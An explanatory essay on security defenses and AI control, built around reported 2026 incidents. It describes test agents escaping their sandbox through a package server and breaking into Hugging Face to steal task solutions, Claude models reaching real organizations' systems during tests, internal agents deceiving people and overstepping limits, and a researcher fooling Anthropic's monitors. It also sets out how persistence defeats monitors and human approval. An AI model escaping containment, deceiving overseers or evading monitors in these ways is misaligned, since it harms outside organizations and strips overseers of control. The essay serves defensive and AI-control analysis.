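Network segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks all traffic between them except approved connections. An attacker can't send an exploit to a machine they have no route to, so they first have to take over one that has a route. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of having a flaw the attacker can exploit. On an undivided network, an attacker who controls one machine and tests all the others has a 99% chance of finding at least one with a flaw. If the company splits the network into 20 segments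 of 50 machines, the attacker can test only the 49 others in the same segment, and the chance falls to 22%. Segmentation is more valuable when testing takes little effort, since a human intruder would rarely have tested 999 machines.

An application allow-list names the programs that a computer may run. Writing thousands of new versions of a malicious program can help an agent evade antivirus software that looks for known versions, but the allow-list still blocks the new ones because they aren't on it. The list doesn't prevent attackers from misusing approved programs.

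Least privilege means giving each account only the rights it needs. An attacker who takes over an account gets only that account's rights, but least privilege doesn't prevent the attacker from getting in.

Rate limits and lockouts cap the number of online attempts. Someone guessing a random six-digit code has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success if the account locks permanently after five tries. If the limit is five tries an hour and the code keeps changing, an attacker who keeps guessing for a year has about a 4% chance. As with crash limits on phones, an attacker can stay under the limit by spreading the attempts out. Five tries on each of 10,000 accounts give a 5% chance of getting into at least one, so defenders also need to watch the total number of failures across all accounts.

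Some of these defenses need more consistent enforcement than others. Least privilege still helps if it covers only some accounts, because an attacker who takes over one of those gains little. Phishing-resistant login helps much less if a few accounts are exempt, since an attacker can look for those. Segmentation has the same weakness if someone forgets a connection between two parts of the network. So does an allow-list if some computers are in audit mode, which records forbidden programs but lets them run.

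### Persistence and exceptions

*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an August 2026 essay from the security consulting firm TrustedSec, describes uneven enforcement as the main danger. (Noclip is a video-game cheat that lets players walk through walls.) It argues that AI makes attackers persistent, but that persistence does not get them past a defense that works: "A blocked process is still blocked." However, few companies have one consistent boundary. Most have years of overlapping products, with exceptions, forgotten systems and rules that apply in one department but not in the next. AI lets attackers test all of them with little effort.

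Suppose a company has 200 ways to log in, and two of them still accept a password alone. An intruder with time to try ten at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of those two. An agent that tries all 200 finds both. The company's protection was mostly friction, because it relied on intruders giving up early.

TrustedSec also thinks that commentators neglect whether an attacker can reach a flaw. A flaw on a public website is worth much more to an attacker than one behind a login, on an internal network or in a feature that almost nobody turns on, and a better model does not change that.

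This is opinion, without measurements, from a firm that is paid to test companies' defenses. The essay also counts ASLR and control-flow checks as walls, along with login rules and segmentation. But it claims only that they made exploits harder, less reliable and more expensive, and expense protects less when attackers' labor is cheap.

### A flaw that anyone could reach

The pair of WordPress flaws called wp2shell had none of the obstacles that TrustedSec describes. WordPress is software for running websites and has about half a billion installations. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber found the flaws in a weekend using four AI agents. He told the agents to assume a typical installation, because models otherwise tend to report attacks that work only under conditions no attacker would encounter.

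An attacker needed no account, plugin or unusual setting, and a public website has to accept requests from strangers. According to the University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory* (2026), the complete attack gave control of default installations of every version released since December 2025. Owners who kept their sites up to date were therefore exposed, while some running older versions were not, although old versions have other known holes.

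Both flaws are logic errors, so neither memory defenses nor the memory safety of PHP, the main language of WordPress, helps against them. Strong authentication doesn't stop an attack that skips the login. Segmentation and least privilege can limit what an attacker reaches after taking over the website, but they don't protect the website itself.

The remaining option was to fix the flaws quickly. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress released patches on July 17 and forced automatic updates on the affected versions because the flaws were severe. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress, gave paying customers a filter against the attack the same day and scheduled it for free users 30 days later. By July 24, several attackers had exploited the flaws. A forced update doesn't require site owners to act, but TrustedSec advises them to check that it was installed.

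As with Apple's note on the type confusion, the vendor's description was an unreliable guide to urgency. WordPress rated one of the two flaws high in its release notes but critical in its GitHub advisory.

Wordfence calls wp2shell the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress's core in nearly a decade. People had examined that code for more than 20 years, but TrustedSec suspects they focused on the parts they already expected to be interesting.

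### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents happened by accident in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had their usual safeguards off and no direct internet access. Agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the solutions to their tasks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

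| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | Took over an internal server that supplied them with software packages | An alert on June 27; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | An alert on July 5; staff found the takeover and rebuilt the server |
| July 8–9 | Reached the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt server | OpenAI did not detect this until later |
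| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of July 13 |
| July 19–20 | Took over more of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on July 19; OpenAI connected the two incidents on July 20 |

OpenAI therefore had two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face began. After the second, its staff blocked the flaws the agents had used, removed a password-like credential that many agents shared, and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. As with Firefox's prototypes, fixing individual flaws left the route open, and OpenAI later removed the package server from that environment.

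When one agent tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package server, which needed internet access and so was an exception of the kind TrustedSec warns about.

The agents also got around Hugging Face's access limits through exceptions to them. They found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, where phishing-resistant login could not have protected them. They also stole credentials for the company's VPN, a private connection into its network, and used them to get past the restrictions around its source code. Least privilege held in one case, where an agent using GPT-5.6 had one machine's credentials and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets. Agents using the research model found other ways to gain more rights. In under 13 hours,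 they went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

The incident mostly supports TrustedSec's claim. In a commentary for SC Media, David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, lists the weaknesses as overly broad access, long-lived credentials and unsafe data processing, and notes that Hugging Face itself said a capable human could have found the same flaws. But the agents also discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the package server. These don't refute TrustedSec's claim, which is about new kinds of attack, but they make it less reassuring, because a company can enforce every rule consistently and still have a vulnerability in a product it uses to enforce them.

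### Thousands of failures and a late alarm

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 (technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, or about five a minute (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*). An independent review by the evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

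Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Under the simple theory of detection, that many failures should have ended the attack. If the company could see 6,000 of them and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the agents, the agents would have succeeded only about once in 400 tries. The real chance per failure must have been much lower, or the failures were far from independent.

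Hugging Face says the failed attempts hid the successful one. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying it had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new paths. A failed attempt helps defenders only if they recognize it as part of an attack, which also takes work. Hugging Face has language models do part of this work by sorting its security alarms. A combination of several signals eventually revealed the intrusion.

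The timing also favored the agents, which first ran code at Hugging Face on a Saturday and spread through its systems over the weekend. An attack that takes 13 hours can finish before anyone responds to an alarm that waits until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

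The damage was small for such deep access. The agents opened customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected to the tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. According to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune, the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The limited damage is weak evidence for Hugging Face's defenses, because the agents were looking for test solutions and a criminal with the same access might have behaved differently.

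### Intrusions that people directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

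Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, at least 80% of the targets either kept the attackers out or had intrusions that Anthropic could not confirm. Anthropic doesn't say which defenses stopped the failed attempts. The model's false reports of working credentials also hindered the attackers, because people had to check its results. Models have improved much since then, so defenders shouldn't count on such errors.

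The attackers mostly used freely available security tools and ran them from their own machines, where a victim's allow-list has no effect. Anthropic noticed the campaign because of its sustained activity, then spent ten days working out its extent and notified the affected organizations. But no provider monitors an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware.

Later cases were faster or larger. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark describes an intrusion, observed by the security company Sysdig, in which an agent exploited a flaw in a data-analysis notebook and was copying an internal database within an hour. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a wiki entry based on findings by the security company Gambit, reports that one operator used two AI systems to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks.

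Martin (September 2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all accidentally reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Attacks that stay hidden

Like Google's count of zero-days, these cases include only detected attacks. Anthropic found the espionage campaign in its own usage records. Gambit learned of the Mexican breach by recovering the attacker's materials. OpenAI recognized its own agents' intrusion only after finding credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

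Public cases therefore probably overrepresent noisy attackers. If noisy and quiet intrusions were equally common, and victims discovered half of the noisy ones but only 5% of the quiet ones, ten of every eleven known cases would be noisy. An agent that logs in once with a stolen token and copies a few files might never appear in the record, so defenders should be careful about concluding that AI attackers make thousands of mistakes.

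Successful defenses also mostly go unreported. A company has little reason to announce that a security key stopped a phishing attempt, and it often can't tell whether an AI wrote the message.

Martin wrote in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that there are few AI attacks or that many go unnoticed. Searching a random sample of companies for traces of past intrusions would help distinguish the two, because companies would be chosen whether or not they had raised an alarm.

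### Simulated networks, with and without a defender

Simulations avoid this selection because researchers see every attempt. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack on a simulated network called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 5 later completed it in 8 of 10. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the 32 steps. The network had no defenders or defensive software, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

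The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The introduction to the results lists two differences from "The Last Ones", stronger security controls and no route that the designers had planted, but does not list live defenders as a difference.

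Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be very high. The result fits TrustedSec's view that attackers look for gaps between defenses, and it suggests that a strong model can find gaps even in a network designed to be hardened.

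The NCSC has since urged organizations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC tells them to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. Companies can also run agents against their own systems before attackers do. When AISI did this on a copy of its cloud environment, every model it used found something worth fixing.

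*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added an active defender, which the institute's first network lacked. The defender was an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the attacking agent had previously taken over the network, but it compromised no machines when the defender was present. The defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48.

In the other scenario, the defender slowed the attack but did not stop it. The attacker took 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes, and compromised 6 machines instead of 11. The defender had changed the passwords, but the attacker read the new ones in the monitoring system, which recorded the changes and had been left unsecured. In another run of this scenario, the defender noticed the intrusion early but left the passwords unchanged and locked itself out. It lost all 11 machines in about the same time as an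 undefended network.

An active defender can therefore make a big difference, but one with administrator rights and poor habits also gives the attacker something new to exploit. These experiments used models from early 2026 on both sides, and nobody has published a comparable test with an attacking model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the blocked agents began to attack the computers that ran the exercise.

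## The same cost assumptions in safeguards on AI agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers in a test OpenAI had set up. A company that uses such agents therefore needs protection from its own systems as well as from outsiders. AI control means safeguards meant to keep an AI system's actions safe even if the system works against its overseers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe it as security for AI agents.

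Safeguards on AI agents can face the same problem as software mitigations because the agent under oversight may itself try tirelessly to get around them, even if it isn't hostile. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally early that year. On hard tasks, these agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

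An obstacle that makes an employee give up and ask for help may only make an agent try something else. In the inequality V > w·h + r, labor is even cheaper for an agent than for an outside attacker, because the overseer pays for the agent's computing time.

### Withholding a capability or watching its use

Some safeguards withhold a capability from the agent, such as a network route, credentials or permission to act without a person's approval. Others leave the agent able to misbehave and rely on misbehavior being difficult, rare or likely to be noticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, recommends layering several safeguards of both kinds. It says sandboxes and permissions can limit the harm even if other safeguards fail.

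| Safeguard | What it relies on | What an agent gains by persisting |
|---|---|---|
| No network route | The route really being absent | Nothing, unless overseers missed a route |
| No credentials | Passwords and keys staying out of reach | Nothing, unless one is somewhere the agent can read it |
| Approval by an authorized person | The person understanding each request | Little if requests are rare, more if there are hundreds a day |
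| Training to stay within the task | Misbehavior being rare | More runs produce more exceptions |
| Live monitoring | A monitor noticing in time | More chances to go unnoticed, unless a detection stops the agent |
| Later review of records | Reviewers noticing before the harm is permanent | The same, with a longer delay |

Human approval withholds a capability from an agent only while the reviewer stays attentive. Reviewing each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion for one minute would have taken 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Approval therefore works better for a few consequential actions, such as deleting a database, than for every step an agent takes.

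A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how much can depend on a model's own restraint. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access, as was then standard in such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. At that rate, the chance of at least one such case in ten runs is about 90%. The model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

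Withholding a capability can also fail because of a simple mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Overseers can catch such a mistake by trying to connect from inside the test environment before an agent runs there.

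### Security failure or alignment failure

Kapoor and Narayanan write that many AI safety researchers see incidents like these as evidence of a crisis in alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), while security practitioners mostly see companies that neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree with the practitioners. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and that extra money for control would probably do more good than extra money for alignment. But they don't consider control solved, because the methods have to improve as agents do.

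Anthropic has given more than one explanation of its incidents. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

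The same incident can have both kinds of cause. Either a working network block or a model that kept to its task would alone have prevented harm to the outside systems. One advantage for a defender of starting with the block is that its effect is much easier to check.

### What overseers can do and software vendors cannot

Repeated attempts weaken any imperfect check on an agent, just as they weaken a short memory tag. If a monitor catches 90% of forbidden actions and the agent can continue after each detection, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through. If the first detection stops the agent, the chance falls to 10%.

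An overseer controls the computers an AI agent runs on. After one detection, the overseer can halt every copy, read the records, and change the model or its permissions before anyone restarts it. A software vendor can rarely enforce such a stop, because an outside attacker can come back from another address. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an overseer's response of this kind to the incident with Mythos 5. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of the work around the start of October. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

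Overseers also see failed attacks that a software vendor never would. An outside attacker can practice on a private copy of the target, but an agent confined to its overseer's computers has to practice there, where it leaves records. Anthropic searched about 481 million such records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

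If a model reasons in writing, the records can include its plans. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that models of that time would find it very hard to do the same, because they needed written reasoning for hard tasks. In December, however, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the UK institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

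An overseer can also lose these advantages by reacting too late or too little. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August because its first search missed some records. OpenAI resumed its test soon after the second alert, before it had closed the agents' route to the internet. Stopping an agent does not undo the damage if it has already published private data or destroyed the only copy of something.

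Retraining a model after a detection is also less certain to work than patching a program. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. A network block avoids this problem because it works the same way whether the model has improved or has only learned to pass the tests.

All of this assumes that the overseer stays in charge. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" for a model's ability to undermine human control so far that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Overseers of such a model would be in much the same position as a software vendor facing an outside attacker.

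### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Outsiders can't easily judge how much the present safeguards contribute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues, among other things, that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated when the misalignment is unknown and affects a model's behavior everywhere. In February, Anthropic had rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low". It raised the rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

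In October, METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

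Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR says the company's comments did not change the review's conclusions.

An AI agent can be safe only because its model isn't yet capable of causing harm, just as a browser can be safe only because current attackers can't yet break into it. In ExploitBench, V8's defenses stopped GPT-5.5 but not GPT-6 Astra a few months later, although the versions of V8 tested were the same. A finding that an agent's risk is low can expire just as quickly if it depends on the model's limits. A somewhat better model would change the finding less if safeguards were the main reason for the low risk.

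METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

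By August, Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated research, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for that risk. The threshold concerns the speed of AI research, so crossing it is only indirect evidence about a model's ability to evade oversight.

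An AI company has one advantage over a browser maker here, because it knows when its own model is about to become stronger and can test it before giving it more access. The test has to measure what the model can do at full effort. Among the limitations of its report, Anthropic says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

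### Limits set by authority

Rules about who may decide what do not depend on a model being too weak to break them. In September, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the models it develops. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. That last requirement addresses a problem Anthropic found in its own models, which were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

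Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the company's draft code of conduct for its AI models to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code should guide model development from 2027. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, so no results show whether models would follow it.

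A code of conduct trained into a model still relies on misbehavior being rare. The Frontier Model Forum warns that further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo the behavior a company trained in, and that the field has no reliable way to measure how well alignment methods work. An instruction to accept shutdown is a much firmer limit if people can also cut off the model's computing power without its cooperation.

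Limits on what an agent may access do not rely on its training. Companies already apply least privilege to employees without assuming that they are criminals, and they can apply it to agents without first settling whether a model is aligned.

But dismissal and prison also deter employees, and such threats probably don't deter a model. People also work slowly enough that a colleague may notice something odd before much has happened. The agents at Hugging Face needed only hours to gain administrator-level access. A person's authority to stop an agent helps only if that person learns of the problem in time, or if an automatic rule can pause the agent until someone can look.
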